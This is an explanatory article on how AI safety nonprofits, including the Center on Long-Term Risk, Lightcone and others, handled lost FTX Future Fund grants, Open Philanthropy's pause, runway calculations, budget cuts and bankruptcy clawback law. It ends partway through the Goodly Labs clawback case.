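# How AI safety nonprofits cut, paused and reprioritized work after FTX money disappeared in November 2022

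## What AI safety organizations expected from FTX and what stopped

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who had pledged to give his fortune away. During 2022 the foundation he financed became a major funder of AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. In November 2022 the exchange failed and the foundation's grants stopped. Nonprofits that had hired staff or planned programs around the money had to work out how much they had lost and what they could still afford.

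Many of the donors and recipients came from effective altruism (EA), a movement for using evidence and reasoning to do the most good. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reported that Bankman-Fried told journalists he had gone into finance because of the movement's advice to earn money in order to donate it. The movement's longtermists give great weight to humanity's distant future, and so treat AI and engineered pandemics as priorities.

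### The Future Fund

The FTX Foundation made its longtermist grants through the Future Fund, which opened in late February 2022 with Nick Beckstead as chief executive. At launch, the fund's staff announced that they planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. They listed the safe development of AI among their areas of interest and were especially keen on projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

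*Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June 2022. AI accounted for 76 of them, more than any other area, but for only $20 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a 2023 survey based largely on funders' grant databases, estimates that the Future Fund's AI safety grants totaled $32 million between February and August 2022, and that those of Open Philanthropy, probably the field's largest funder, totaled about $46 million in all of 2023. If the estimates are right, the Future Fund committed money to AI safety at a faster rate in its first half-year than Open Philanthropy did in 2023.

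By 1 September the fund's commitments had reached $210 million, according to the fund's own figures, reported in ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). These totals count commitments, some of which were never paid. The research organization MITRE, for example, decided against finalizing a $485,000 grant and had to ask the fund to remove it from its website. Three days after the bankruptcy, Service (2022) reported in *Crypto company's collapse strands scientists* that it was still unclear how much of the $132 million announced in June had reached anyone.

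### How the money reached organizations

The Future Fund gave out money in three ways. Its staff chose some recipients, an open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and a regranting program gave outsiders budgets to make grants to recipients they picked.

| Route | Grants and investments by end of June 2022 | Approximate total | Of which in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-led grants | 25 | $73 million | 1 |
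| Open call | 69 | $26 million | 15 |
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 |

Regranting mattered most for AI safety, at least by number of grants. *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (Aschenbrenner and Beckstead, 2022) announced a first group of 21 independent, part-time grantmakers, and by April the fund had more than 100. Each had a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. Regrantors recommended promising people and projects, and the fund's staff screened each recommendation for possible harms and conflicts of interest, usually approving it within 72 hours.

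The resulting grants listed by Beckstead and colleagues include $37,500 for one person's AI safety research, up to $490,000 for a summer school in machine learning safety, and $5 million for Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant on top of language models. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, a post on the blog Aceso Under Glass by a regrant recipient, says the program supported many independent AI safety researchers. Individuals rarely publish budgets or annual reviews, so the effect of the collapse on them is harder to trace than its effect on organizations.

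Funders sometimes pay large grants in instalments. Until the last instalment arrives, the recipient has a committed grant, which the funder has agreed to make but has not fully paid. The clearest documented case comes from outside AI safety and involves a different Bankman-Fried foundation. The news organization ProPublica (2022) had received $1.6 million of a three-year, $5 million grant when FTX failed, and expected the remaining payments in April 2023 and April 2024.

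We can only infer how far the Future Fund's AI safety grants followed schedules of this kind, but the fund owed a great deal. Bloomberg News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen In All Corners Of His Empire* cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter as saying that about $90 million in promised grants would never be paid. That is more than two fifths of the $210 million the fund had committed by September, although it may have promised more later.

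### Why a young nonprofit would plan around it

Organizations had also counted on money that nobody had formally promised them, such as the renewal of a grant or the success of a pending application. The Future Fund had given its grantees several reasons to expect this money. Its staff had asked for ambitious plans. They paid regrantors partly according to whether the fund later supported the projects they had seeded, so follow-on funding was part of the design. The fund's backer, Sam Bankman-Fried, was worth $26 billion at his peak, and large professional investors had examined FTX and put money into it.

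Fast grant decisions also encouraged people to commit themselves. In one biosecurity case, the fund approved a regrant within 24 hours, and a law student took up policy work instead of accepting a pending offer from a law firm.

An organization makes the equivalent commitment when it hires someone or signs a lease, since both bring continuing costs. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives a rule of thumb that an employee costs about twice their gross salary once payroll taxes, office space, travel and computing are included. A nonprofit that hired three researchers on a one-year grant had therefore taken on a large yearly cost that only a renewal or another funder could cover. Even Rethink Priorities, an established research organization, later acknowledged that three of its teams had built their strategies partly on FTX funding, both for itself and for others in the movement.

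However, nothing in the fund's public posts guaranteed that a project funded in 2022 would receive money in 2023. The fund's staff said their main objective for 2022 was to test new funding models, including the open call and the regranting program. They gave the regranting program a trial period that ended in the autumn, and they had no plans for another open call in the near term.

### The collapse, 10 and 11 November 2022

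The trouble became public in early November, when the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda Research, a trading firm Bankman-Fried also owned, held too much of its wealth in a token FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw $6 billion in 72 hours, and Bankman-Fried failed to raise the billions needed to keep the exchange going.

On Thursday 10 November the Future Fund's team resigned. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote that they could no longer process grants and that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". They did not say which grants or how much money. They gave grantees an email address and offered to answer questions in a personal capacity.

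FTX filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy the next morning, and Bankman-Fried resigned as chief executive (Morris, 2022, *FTX files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO*). Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law lets a company restructure its debts under court supervision while it continues to operate. The filing covered about 130 related companies, and DW put the number of creditors at more than 100,000. These companies form the FTX estate, which must collect assets and repay customers and other creditors. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud, having misappropriated billions of dollars of customers' deposits (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced To 25 Years In Prison*).

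Organizations also could not be sure of keeping money they had already received, because the bankruptcy estate might attempt a clawback, a legal demand to return money the company paid out before it failed.

### Open Philanthropy's pause

Open Philanthropy, the other large source of AI safety money, announced a funding pause on the same day as the resignations. Now called Coefficient Giving, it draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A few hours before the Future Fund's team published its letter, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (Karnofsky, 2022) that it would pause most new longtermist funding commitments, which meant new grants for AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the EA community. He hoped the pause would last about a month.

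During the pause, Open Philanthropy would still honor its existing commitments and pay what was needed to spare its core grantees costly disruption. It would also keep making some grants, mostly small or urgent ones that seemed very likely to meet whatever standard it settled on. Applications stayed open, but staff would not evaluate most of them until the pause ended.

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but the Future Fund's grantees would now turn to it, and it would have to choose among many more proposals. If a funder has $10 million to give and receives $20 million of good proposals, it can support half of them. If groups that have lost their FTX grants submit another $10 million of proposals, the same budget covers only a third, and some of the groups that miss out will never have dealt with FTX. Karnofsky added that Open Philanthropy's available capital had already fallen over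 the previous year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped, and that the longtermist community had been growing. Both changes would have raised the standard for funding somewhat even if FTX had survived.

The delay itself was a problem for any group short of cash. An organization's runway is the number of months it can operate on the money it holds, at its planned rate of spending. A group with $600,000 in the bank that spends $100,000 a month has a runway of six months. If it must wait two months before a funder looks at its application, it has four months left when the review begins.

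Readers of the announcement disagreed about whether to raise the standard for grants. One argued that there were still as many talented people and good ideas as before, so an additional dollar would now achieve unusually much. This reader suggested that Open Philanthropy ask the former Future Fund team which of its grants it had thought best. Another reader doubted that an FTX grant showed a project was worth funding, and preferred grants of about three months to help people move on to other work.

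The pause ended around the turn of the year, as Karnofsky (2023) explained on 30 January in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Staff had ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, and a number of grants from FTX-linked funders, by asking which of any two they would keep if they could make only one. They then compared the ranking with a yearly budget that the available capital could sustain for decades. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own grantmaking in that period, by dollar value, would have met the new standard outright, and about 70% would have if grants that met certain conditions were included. Karnofsky's best single estimate was 55%.

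Karnofsky still expected total longtermist spending to stay level or rise in the coming years, because so many good projects now lacked a funder. The outlook was worse for individual grantees, since work good enough for a grant in 2021 might no longer qualify for renewal in 2023.

### Organizations with different exposure

The groups that faced these conditions differed a good deal in what they did and in how much of it concerned AI.

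Rethink Priorities researches several subjects, including AI. Its review of 2022 says that its General Longtermism team also looked into nanotechnology strategy and a forecasting center to give early warning of dangers that year. Rethink Priorities is also a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that holds money and employs staff for projects that are not their own legal entities. A shortage of money at a fiscal sponsor can therefore affect projects that outsiders think of as independent.

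The Center on Long-Term Risk tries to prevent futures that contain suffering on an astronomical scale. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022), most of its research concerns conflict between advanced AI systems. It also studies more abstract questions about cooperation and runs fellowships for people who want to enter the field.

Of the four organizations described here, only the Alignment Research Center works solely on AI safety. It looks for ways to make AI systems act in line with human interests, focusing on methods that would still work on much more capable systems. It had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation earlier in 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center — General Support* records another grant of the same size in November 2022 but doesn't give the day, so the decision may have come before the pause.

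Lightcone Infrastructure ran shared offices and LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers publish and debate. It described its aims broadly, as improving human rationality and the long-term future. In September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy awarded it $4.5 million over two years, according to the copy of the grant record in Longterm Wiki's *Lightcone Infrastructure*.

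## Working out the loss and pausing new spending

Some grantees learned that their payments had stopped even before the Future Fund's team resigned. Markus Amalthea Magnuson ran the Altruistic Agency, which gave free technical help to EA organizations. On Wednesday 9 November he got confirmation that the fund had stopped paying out. He had lost all the funding for his next year of operations, and by Sunday he was appealing for new donors in *How the FTX crash damaged the Altruistic Agency* (Magnuson, 2022).

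According to Devex's *What will FTX's collapse mean for global health and development*, the Rajalakshmi Children Foundation, a charity outside AI safety, had expected several years of support from the Future Fund but had received no message from it. Reliable facts about the bankruptcy would take even longer to emerge. Two days after the filing, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel warned in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022) that a legal process lasting years had only just begun.

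Organizations therefore had to estimate their losses from their own bank statements, grant agreements and emails. No AI safety nonprofit is known to have published the inventory it drew up that month. The best guide to what an inventory had to contain is *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy's mid-November call for applications from Future Fund grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity or EA community building. The call was open to people who had never received some or all of their committed money, people who had received it but wanted to set it aside, and people whose funding had suffered in some other way. On the form, Open Philanthropy asked applicants how much the fund had promised and how much of that it had not paid.

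### The inventory

Take an invented nonprofit that had planned its next year around $1.5 million. In mid-November its inventory might have looked like this.

| Kind of money | In the plan | What the nonprofit could count on |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from other donors | $350,000 | All of it |
| FTX money received and spent | $0 | Nothing more, and perhaps a demand for repayment |
| FTX money received and unspent | $200,000 | Cash in the bank that it might have to give back |
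| FTX grant committed but unpaid | $300,000 | Nothing for the budget, and perhaps a claim in the bankruptcy |
| FTX renewal expected but unsigned | $400,000 | Nothing |
| Application pending with another funder | $250,000 | A later decision, with more competition |

Only $350,000 of the $1.5 million was certain, or $550,000 if the nonprofit could use the FTX money it still held.

For FTX money they had already received and spent, nonprofits needed little more than a record of each amount and the date it arrived, because the estate's power to demand repayment depended partly on that date.

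FTX money that had been received but not spent was harder to measure, because most organizations keep grants from different donors in one account. Oliver Habryka, who led Lightcone, gave an example in a later discussion on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruism. Suppose an organization with $3 million received another $1 million from FTX, and a year later had $2 million left. It could say that it spent the FTX money first and has none left, or that it spent the other money first and still has the full $1 million. Habryka leaned towards treating half of the FTX money as spent, because half of the whole account had been spent, which would leave $500,000. He admitted that this method has flaws, since a month-by-month calculation can give a different answer.

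When a grant had been committed but not paid, the wording of the paperwork mattered. The counsel explained that a grantee with a binding agreement might qualify as an unsecured creditor, meaning someone who is owed money but has no collateral to seize. It was unclear whether anything would be left for such creditors, especially those who had not been customers of the exchange. Even customers' claims were priced at only 5 to 8 cents on the dollar, according to a forum commenter who cited Bloomberg.

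Magnuson's position was weaker, because the fund had approved his grant but he had signed nothing. He was setting up a Belgian public interest foundation, which requires a royal decree, and the decree had not yet come through. Without it he could not open a bank account, complete the fund's vetting or receive the money. He wrote that the grants people called committed "weren't really, it turned out".

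Many people were probably in a similar position. A forum commenter said the fund had recently finished a large round of regrants, many of which it had approved but not paid. Several people the commenter spoke to had believed that the committed money was already in a separate legal entity, protected from FTX's troubles. In mid-November, grantees could not count on unpaid grants in their budgets, whether they had a signed agreement or only an approval email, but a signed agreement was worth keeping for the bankruptcy court.

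Nonprofits could simply remove expected but unsigned Future Fund money, such as renewals and pending applications, from their plans. Some of this money was indirect and easy to overlook. Open Philanthropy gave the example of a group that had hoped for money from a Future Fund grantee that had planned to pass on part of its grant. On 13 November a forum user asked whether anyone would replace the money behind the AI Worldview Prize, the fund's contest for arguments about the future of AI.

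FTX's collapse also affected organizations that had never dealt with it, because its grantees would now apply to the remaining funders. Jack Lewars, who ran the donor-recruitment charity One for the World, wrote in *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding* (Lewars, 2022) that two sources had accounted for about 85% of the funding the effective altruism movement expected. He cited estimates of FTX's expected share of longtermist grants in 2022 that ranged from 28% to 40%.

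Organizations could rely more on those funders if they already had an agreement. Open Philanthropy had promised to honor its existing commitments during its pause, but it offered new applicants much less certainty. It told Future Fund grantees that it would judge them by the same rising standard as other applicants and might turn down a sizeable fraction, although it would take the benefits of stability into account. It aimed to answer within six weeks, or by the applicant's deadline in urgent cases, but warned that it might take longer.

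### When a promise appears as income

A board could miss the loss in its organization's accounts. Under US accounting rules, a nonprofit generally records an unconditional promise of money as income in the year the donor makes it, even if the cash will arrive over several years, and lists the unpaid part as an asset.

ProPublica had received $1.6 million of its $5 million grant. If a grant like this was unconditional, the recipient would have reported roughly the full $5 million as income in the first year and the unpaid balance of about $3.4 million as an asset. A board that looked only at total income and net assets in November 2022 would have thought the organization was healthy. It could have approved new positions based on money that no longer existed, because the accounts would include the promised money until somebody wrote it off.

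No AI safety nonprofit has publicly said that its board was misled this way, so the danger is an inference from the accounting rules. A nonprofit can avoid it by giving its board a separate statement that shows the cash in the bank and lists each unpaid promise by funder, marked as signed or unsigned.

### The argument for a short pause

The debate over pausing began before the Future Fund's team had resigned. On 8 November, Young, NunoSempere and colleagues (2022) started an EA Forum thread, *FTX Crisis. What we know and some forecasts on what will happen*, to collect what people knew. They soon estimated a chance of about 90% that Bankman-Fried would fail to raise the money he needed, and warned that there would probably be far less funding for the causes he supported.

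Early the next morning Peter Hartree, a forum member, advised most readers to ignore the story for at least two weeks and get back to work. He thought more than 90% of them had no decision to make yet. Habryka disagreed twenty minutes later. He wrote that at Lightcone he was likely to "delay any major expenses for a few weeks" and to treat a serious funding shortage as a real possibility when making decisions. Several very large expenses were coming up, and he expected to make much worse choices if he ignored the news. Another commenter, Ozzie Gooen, was putting off some sizeable spending decisions for one to two weeks.

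Hartree replied that he had meant most readers, not all. He suggested that one person at each major EA organization follow the story and keep colleagues informed, so that everyone else could keep working. Habryka and Gooen were describing their plans, and neither named the purchases or said in the thread when they would make them.

Waiting usually makes sense when a nonprofit expects to know much more about its funding within a few weeks, because it can postpone a spending decision but may not be able to reverse one. A nonprofit that delays buying $20,000 of equipment for three weeks loses only three weeks' use of it if the funding turns out to be safe. But if it signs a two-year lease at $10,000 a month and the funding turns out to be gone, it owes $240,000 and must find a new tenant or negotiate its way out.

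After Open Philanthropy announced its pause, a contributor to another EA Forum discussion extended this reasoning to organizations without FTX grants, warning that their funders might redirect money to projects that FTX had supported. The contributor advised them to put hiring, purchases and other financial decisions on hold until the situation was clearer, and then rework their budgets.

This was sensible advice for a group waiting to hear about a renewal. It was less useful to a group that already had two years of money in the bank from a donor unconnected to FTX, because that group had little to learn from the next few weeks.

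### The argument against

Even a brief pause has drawbacks. Researchers wait for equipment, and a venue may go to another customer. Hartree also raised the problem of distraction in a first comment, since an organization can lose a good deal of work if its whole staff spends the week following the news.

Some individual researchers living on grants could not pause their spending, because their largest expenses were rent and food. Nonlinear, a small nonprofit, offered Future Fund grantees less than $10,000 each in bridge funding to keep them going until a longer grant could be decided (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022, *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*). The application form took under ten minutes. A Nonlinear intern later reported that about 40 people had applied and about ten had been approved, with the money going to the most urgent cases.

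The head of ALLFED, a nonprofit that works on feeding people after a global catastrophe, made a more ambitious argument on the EA Forum that the best course for the long-term future was to keep the movement's funding at its 2022 rate and probably to raise it. The commenter wrote that analyses of how fast to spend had tended to ignore the chance of new donors, and that one estimate from before the collapse had predicted another 3.5 EA billionaires by 2027. The commenter suggested that the movement could spend heavily for five years, which would produce concrete results that helped attract new donors, and reconsider if none appeared. The argument would appeal most to people who expected advanced AI soon, since money saved for later decades might come too late. The commenter acknowledged a possible bias as the head of an organization that needed funding.

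This advice concerned the movement's total spending, and only funders with money in reserve could act on it. A nonprofit with four months of cash cannot keep spending at its old rate on the chance that new billionaires will appear by 2027. The prediction also came before the movement lost the donor who had done most to make such forecasts look plausible. The argument is a reason for an organization with secure funding not to pause, because pausing would mean giving up useful work for very little protection.

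### Pauses that last too long or cover too much

A pause is useful only while the organization is waiting for an answer that will arrive reasonably soon. Open Philanthropy hoped to settle its new standard in about a month but did not announce the end of its pause until 30 January 2023. A nonprofit waiting for that decision could set a date in December to review its own pause, and extend it once if necessary. In the bankruptcy, the counsel expected FTX to file partial lists of its assets, debts and creditors within days, but settling who would have to return money could take years, so an organization that paused spending until the FTX affair became clear might never have resumed.

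No AI safety nonprofit has published an account of a spending pause that lasted too long, so the signs of one must also be inferred. Managers might be unable to say what information they are still waiting for. The same purchase requests might keep coming back for approval after funders have given their answers, or the organization might be spending well below even its reduced budget.

The evidence is better for what a very broad pause looks like from outside. The EA Infrastructure Fund makes grants to projects that support the movement, and had twice funded Magnuson's agency. On 6 December *The EA Infrastructure Fund seems to have paused its grantmaking* passed on reports that the fund had stopped making new grants and had stopped paying some it had already approved. It added that a search for an official explanation had found none. Someone who had applied about a week earlier replied that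 they had heard nothing and had not thought this unusual.

The reports were second-hand, and the fund may have had legal reasons it could not discuss. But the effect on its grantees would have been much like that of FTX's own failure. A group that had hired someone because its grant was approved would now have to find the salary elsewhere, even if it had never received a dollar from FTX. If people were learning from a forum post that they would not receive payments they had been promised, the pause had spread well beyond new commitments.

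Open Philanthropy limited this damage by making exceptions for existing commitments and urgent requests. A nonprofit could draw a similar line in its own spending. It would keep paying salaries, rent and invoices, and making small purchases its staff needed to work. It would pause only new purchases above a set amount and contracts that would still cost money after the review date. Habryka argued that groups with unavoidable bills should generally pay them, even out of FTX money, rather than shut down or default.

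## Recalculating the runway and cutting the budget

During a pause, managers could work out how long their money would last and how much they needed to cut. The basic calculation is a single division:

Runway in months = available cash ÷ monthly spending

The invented nonprofit in the inventory above had planned to spend $125,000 a month. At that rate, the $350,000 it could count on would last 2.8 months, and the $550,000 that included its unspent FTX money would last 4.4 months. It needed to plan with both figures until it knew whether it might have to repay the FTX money.

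Monthly spending won't fall unless a group cuts it, and it may be about to rise. Suppose a group spent $80,000 a month in 2022 but has signed contracts that will raise its spending to $110,000 a month in 2023. With $550,000 in the bank, it has five months of runway, although last year's average would suggest nearly seven.

Cutting spending by a given percentage lengthens the runway by a larger percentage. If the nonprofit with $550,000 cuts its monthly spending by 30%, from $125,000 to $87,500, its runway grows by 43%, from 4.4 months to 6.3. To double its runway, it would have to halve its spending. The cut helps less if it is delayed. If notice periods keep spending at $125,000 a month for another two months, the nonprofit has $300,000 left when the cut begins, and its money lasts 5.4 months in total.

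### How long the money has to last

A group needs enough runway to look for a replacement grant and to close down properly if it doesn't find one. Suppose writing an application takes one month, getting a decision takes four and receiving the money takes one, and the group owes its staff two months' notice. With six months of runway, it must give notice at the end of the fourth month, before the funder has decided. Even a successful application would bring in money only as the account reached zero. With eight months, the group could wait for the decision and still pay everyone through their notice period.

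In late 2022, Open Philanthropy aimed to give Future Fund grantees a decision within six weeks but did not promise to, so nobody could be sure how long a decision would take.

Stefan Torges, who ran operations at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), published its appeal for donations on 8 December 2022 (Torges, 2022). CLR then had six months of runway, enough to last until early June. It wanted at least nine months, to give it time to seek a grant from a large institutional funder in the first half of 2023.

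### CLR's cuts and fundraising goals

CLR had reached six months of runway only by cutting its original 2023 budget by 30% and taking other steps to save money, including voluntary pay cuts by staff. It then set three fundraising goals.

| Goal | Amount sought | Resulting runway | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | $750,000 | 9 months | Time to seek a large institutional grant |
| Main | $2,170,000 | 12 months | Reversing some of the budget cuts |
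| Stretch | $3,180,000 | 15 months | A slightly larger team |

A commenter asked whether a donation would be wasted if CLR missed its goals. The reply was that CLR might have to shrink, or shrink sooner, if it missed even the minimal goal, but that short-term insolvency was very unlikely.

The following estimates of CLR's monthly spending are based on these goals and are not CLR's own figures. If $750,000 pays for three more months, CLR was spending about $250,000 a month after the cuts and had about $1.5 million for its six months of runway. If $250,000 was 70% of the original budget, that budget was about $357,000 a month, and the cut saved about $107,000 a month.

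The main goal would have brought the total to $3.67 million, or about $306,000 a month over twelve months, which would have reversed roughly half of the cut. The stretch goal would have provided $312,000 a month over fifteen months, so nearly all of the extra $1 million would have paid for three more months of work rather than a larger team.

The reconstruction assumes that monthly spending would stay constant, no other income would arrive, and the minimal goal would reverse none of the cuts. It also gives a higher figure than CLR's published plans. In CLR's *Budget* for 2023, core spending comes to £1.83 million, or about £152,000 a month (roughly $186,000 at the exchange rate of early December 2022).

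Part of the gap must come from costs missing from the budget because the Effective Altruism Foundation, the Swiss charity from which CLR grew, paid them on CLR's behalf. The higher figure also fits the appeal better, because CLR said that meeting its main goal would reverse only some of the cut, and at $186,000 a month the goal would have been enough to reverse all of it.

### What counts as available cash

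The length of a runway also depends on what an organization counts. CLR's *Annual report and financial statements* (2022) lists £914,356 in cash at the end of that year, enough for almost exactly six months at £152,000 a month. But about £119,000 of CLR's money was restricted to making grants to others, and it owed about £108,000 in bills and other short-term debts. The remaining £688,000 would have lasted four and a half months.

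The monthly figure also needs correcting because it includes about £13,000 of depreciation, an accounting charge that spreads the cost of past purchases over several years and uses no cash. Without it, CLR had just under five months of runway.

CLR's trustees dealt with this problem by requiring at least three months of operating expenses in CLR's own bank accounts, and at least six months when they included money that donors had committed and money that partner organizations held for CLR. CLR met both requirements at the end of 2022. The bank balance is the safer guide after a funder fails, because the broader measure depends on how reliable the donors are.

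### How much of the shortfall came from FTX

CLR blamed its shortfall on "recent events" and did not name FTX. The timing makes it fairly clear that CLR meant FTX's collapse, and Open Philanthropy had used the same phrase in the title of its call for applications from Future Fund grantees. CLR's *Transparency* page also attributes its smaller 2023 budget to a funding shortfall, but does not identify the funder.

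CLR's best-documented connection to FTX is indirect, through one of its funders, the Swiss foundation Polaris Ventures. Polaris co-founder Ruairi Donnelly had been FTX's chief of staff and chaired CLR's board until July 2023. He had asked FTX to send the foundation tokens in place of $562,000 of his salary, according to *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a WSJ Pro Bankruptcy report. The foundation sold tokens for millions of dollars in 2019 and 2020, and still had an FTX account when the exchange froze withdrawals. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec's charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal, puts the frozen amount at $30 million.

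CLR depended heavily on donors with close ties to it. Of the £3.38 million it received between July 2021 and December 2022, £2.73 million came from related parties, meaning people or organizations connected to those who run the charity. The accounts do not name these donors, so Polaris's share is unknown.

A frozen account would not necessarily have forced Polaris to reduce its grants. Polaris had about $200 million in assets in July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* page, and $30 million is 15% of that. FTX's collapse probably contributed to CLR's shortfall through Polaris, through the wider shortage of longtermist money, or both. The public record does not show how much each contributed.

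CLR's costs had also been rising. In the 18 months to December 2022, it spent £567,354 on building improvements, equal to nearly four months of its 2023 core budget. Its yearly budget for rent rose from £171,544 to £365,000. These decisions left CLR with less cash and higher fixed costs when funding became uncertain, though they may have looked reasonable when it expected to grow.

### Choosing what to cut

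The 30% cut was relative to what CLR had planned to spend in 2023, which was probably more than its 2022 budget. Compared with the 2022 budget, the cut was therefore probably smaller than 30%.

| CLR core budget | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries, national insurance and pensions | £1,272,973 | £808,536 | −36% |
| Rent, energy and utilities | £191,989 | £441,000 | +130% |
| Travel and accommodation | £104,300 | £25,000 | −76% |
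| Research contractors and events | £71,379 | £0 | −100% |
| All core spending | £1,945,554 | £1,826,523 | −6% |

The total includes other costs, including depreciation, which rose sharply after the building work. Without depreciation, the core budget fell by 13%. The voluntary pay cuts explain only part of the fall in staff costs. CLR had budgeted far more for staff in 2022 than it spent, and at least one senior researcher left that year. CLR didn't publish how much pay staff gave up.

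An organization in this position can cut every budget line by the same percentage, reduce pay, or drop whole activities. An across-the-board cut is quick, and managers don't have to argue over which team matters most. But some costs are fixed. If an organization spends a quarter of its budget on rent and has two years left on its lease, a 30% cut to the total means a 40% cut to everything else. CLR's rent made a uniform cut impossible. Spreading the loss evenly can also leave several projects with too little money to finish.

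Pay cuts take effect quickly and keep a research team together. An organization can reverse them when money arrives, whereas it may never win back a researcher it has let go. But they save less than people might expect. If staff costs make up half the budget, a 10% pay cut reduces total spending by 5% and extends a six-month runway to about 6.3 months. Cutting total spending by 30% through pay alone would require a 60% pay cut. Voluntary cuts are also unequal, because someone with savings can agree to one more easily than someone supporting a family. Staff may feel pressure to volunteer, and the ones with the best outside offers may leave.

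Dropping a whole activity can save much more, because it also removes the travel, catering, contractors and staff time. CLR had planned to expand its outreach and events in 2023, but warned that it would have to cut back these plans without more capacity. It held a retreat for 33 people in October 2022 and hoped to hold another in 2023 if resources allowed, but the trustees' list of that year's activities in the *Annual report and financial statements* (2023) does not include one. CLR did run its introductory course and its summer research fellowship. Its spending on events fell from £61,643 in the 18 months to the end of 2022 to £4,315 in 2023.

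How much an organization can save this way without losing staff depends on what it does. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the movement and runs the EA Forum, spent between $4.8 million and $5.8 million less in 2023 than in 2022 but kept its core staff at 37. It could do this because staff accounted for only about 20% of its spending. Staff accounted for nearly half of cash spending in CLR's 2023 budget, so CLR could not have made a comparable saving from travel and events.

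The choice also depends on how long the shortage is likely to last. If a new grant is likely within six months, temporary pay cuts and canceled events can keep a team together until it arrives. If the money is gone for good, these measures only delay the decision to shrink while cash runs down. CEA was waiting for a new chief executive in 2023 and tried to avoid changes that would be hard to reverse. For an AI safety group in December 2022, the sensible course was probably to make reversible cuts at once and set a date for deciding on permanent ones, early enough that it could still afford notice pay.

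### What the appeal raised and what CLR did next

CLR passed its minimal fundraising goal, but would have missed it without a $1 million gift from an anonymous donor. *CLR Fundraiser 2022* lists 19 gifts, worth about $1.5 million at the exchange rates of the time. The $1 million gift and €387,000 from a second anonymous donor made up more than 90% of the total.

The result fell between CLR's minimal and main goals. On the reconstructed figures, CLR now had about $3 million, enough for twelve months if it kept all its cuts, or just under ten if it spent at the rate in its main goal.

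CLR seems to have chosen to make its money last longer. Its core spending in 2023, excluding depreciation, was £1.69 million, within about 1% of the reduced budget. Staff costs were 16% over budget, so it must have spent less than planned on other things. Its income for the year was £3.04 million, nearly all from grants, and its cash in the bank more than doubled to £2.07 million. CLR could have afforded smaller cuts, but in December 2022 it did not know that this money would come.

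The office was harder to cut. CLR gave notice that it would leave at the end of 2024, and wrote £139,717 off the value of its building improvements because of the move. The trustees also decided to gradually raise their broader reserve requirement from six to twelve months of expenses. By the time they approved the 2023 accounts in October 2024, CLR had more than twelve months of reserves by that measure.

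## Deciding what to do with FTX money already received

The hypothetical nonprofit in the inventory above held $200,000 of unspent FTX money, about a month and a half of runway if the estate did not claim it back. The estate could also demand money that a grantee had already spent, a liability that a bank balance does not show. Boards had to decide how much to set aside before they knew whether the estate would ask for anything.

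### What a bankrupt company can take back

The estate's main tool was section 548 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, the federal rule on fraudulent transfers, which can apply even if the recipient took no part in any fraud. The rule covers payments a company made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, a period that began on 11 November 2020 for FTX. The Future Fund opened in February 2022, so every grant it paid before the collapse fell within that period.

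An estate can challenge a payment as actual or constructive fraud. A payment is actual fraud if the company made it intending to hinder, delay or defraud the people it owed. It is constructive fraud, even without bad intent, if the company received much less than it gave while it was insolvent or in similar financial trouble. When an insolvent company gives $100,000 to a charity, its creditors have $100,000 less to share, whereas if it had spent the money on computers worth $100,000, they could still sell the computers.

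A recipient who acted in good faith can keep a payment only to the extent that they gave the company something of value in return. The U.S. Code defines value here as property, or the payment or securing of a debt. The computer seller can therefore keep the $100,000. A charity that spent its grant on research gave FTX nothing in return, so this clause does not protect it, even if it acted in good faith.

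In 1998 Congress added an exception for gifts to charity. A gift does not count as constructive fraud if it is no more than 15% of the donor's gross income for the year, or if it is larger but fits the donor's usual pattern of giving. The exception covers only gifts by a "natural person", meaning a human being, so it does not extend to grants from a company or foundation. It also does not protect against claims of actual fraud.

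The same section covers promises as well as payments. A grantee with a signed but unpaid grant could file a claim in the bankruptcy, but the estate could ask the court to cancel the promise.

The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 546* generally gives an estate two years from the start of the case to sue, or up to almost a year more if the first trustee takes over late in that period. For FTX, the deadline was about 11 November 2024, so a grantee that had heard nothing by the end of 2022 could still be sued for almost two more years.

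### How a court applied the law to an innocent grantee

The estate's case against Goodly Labs shows that accepting a grant in good faith can offer little protection. Goodly, a small nonprofit focused on artificial intelligence, received $500,000 from the FTX Foundation in March 2022 and another $185,000 on 17 October, less than four weeks before the bankruptcy. The estate sued under federal law and a similar Delaware statute on 8 November 2024, three days before the second anniversary of the bankruptcy.

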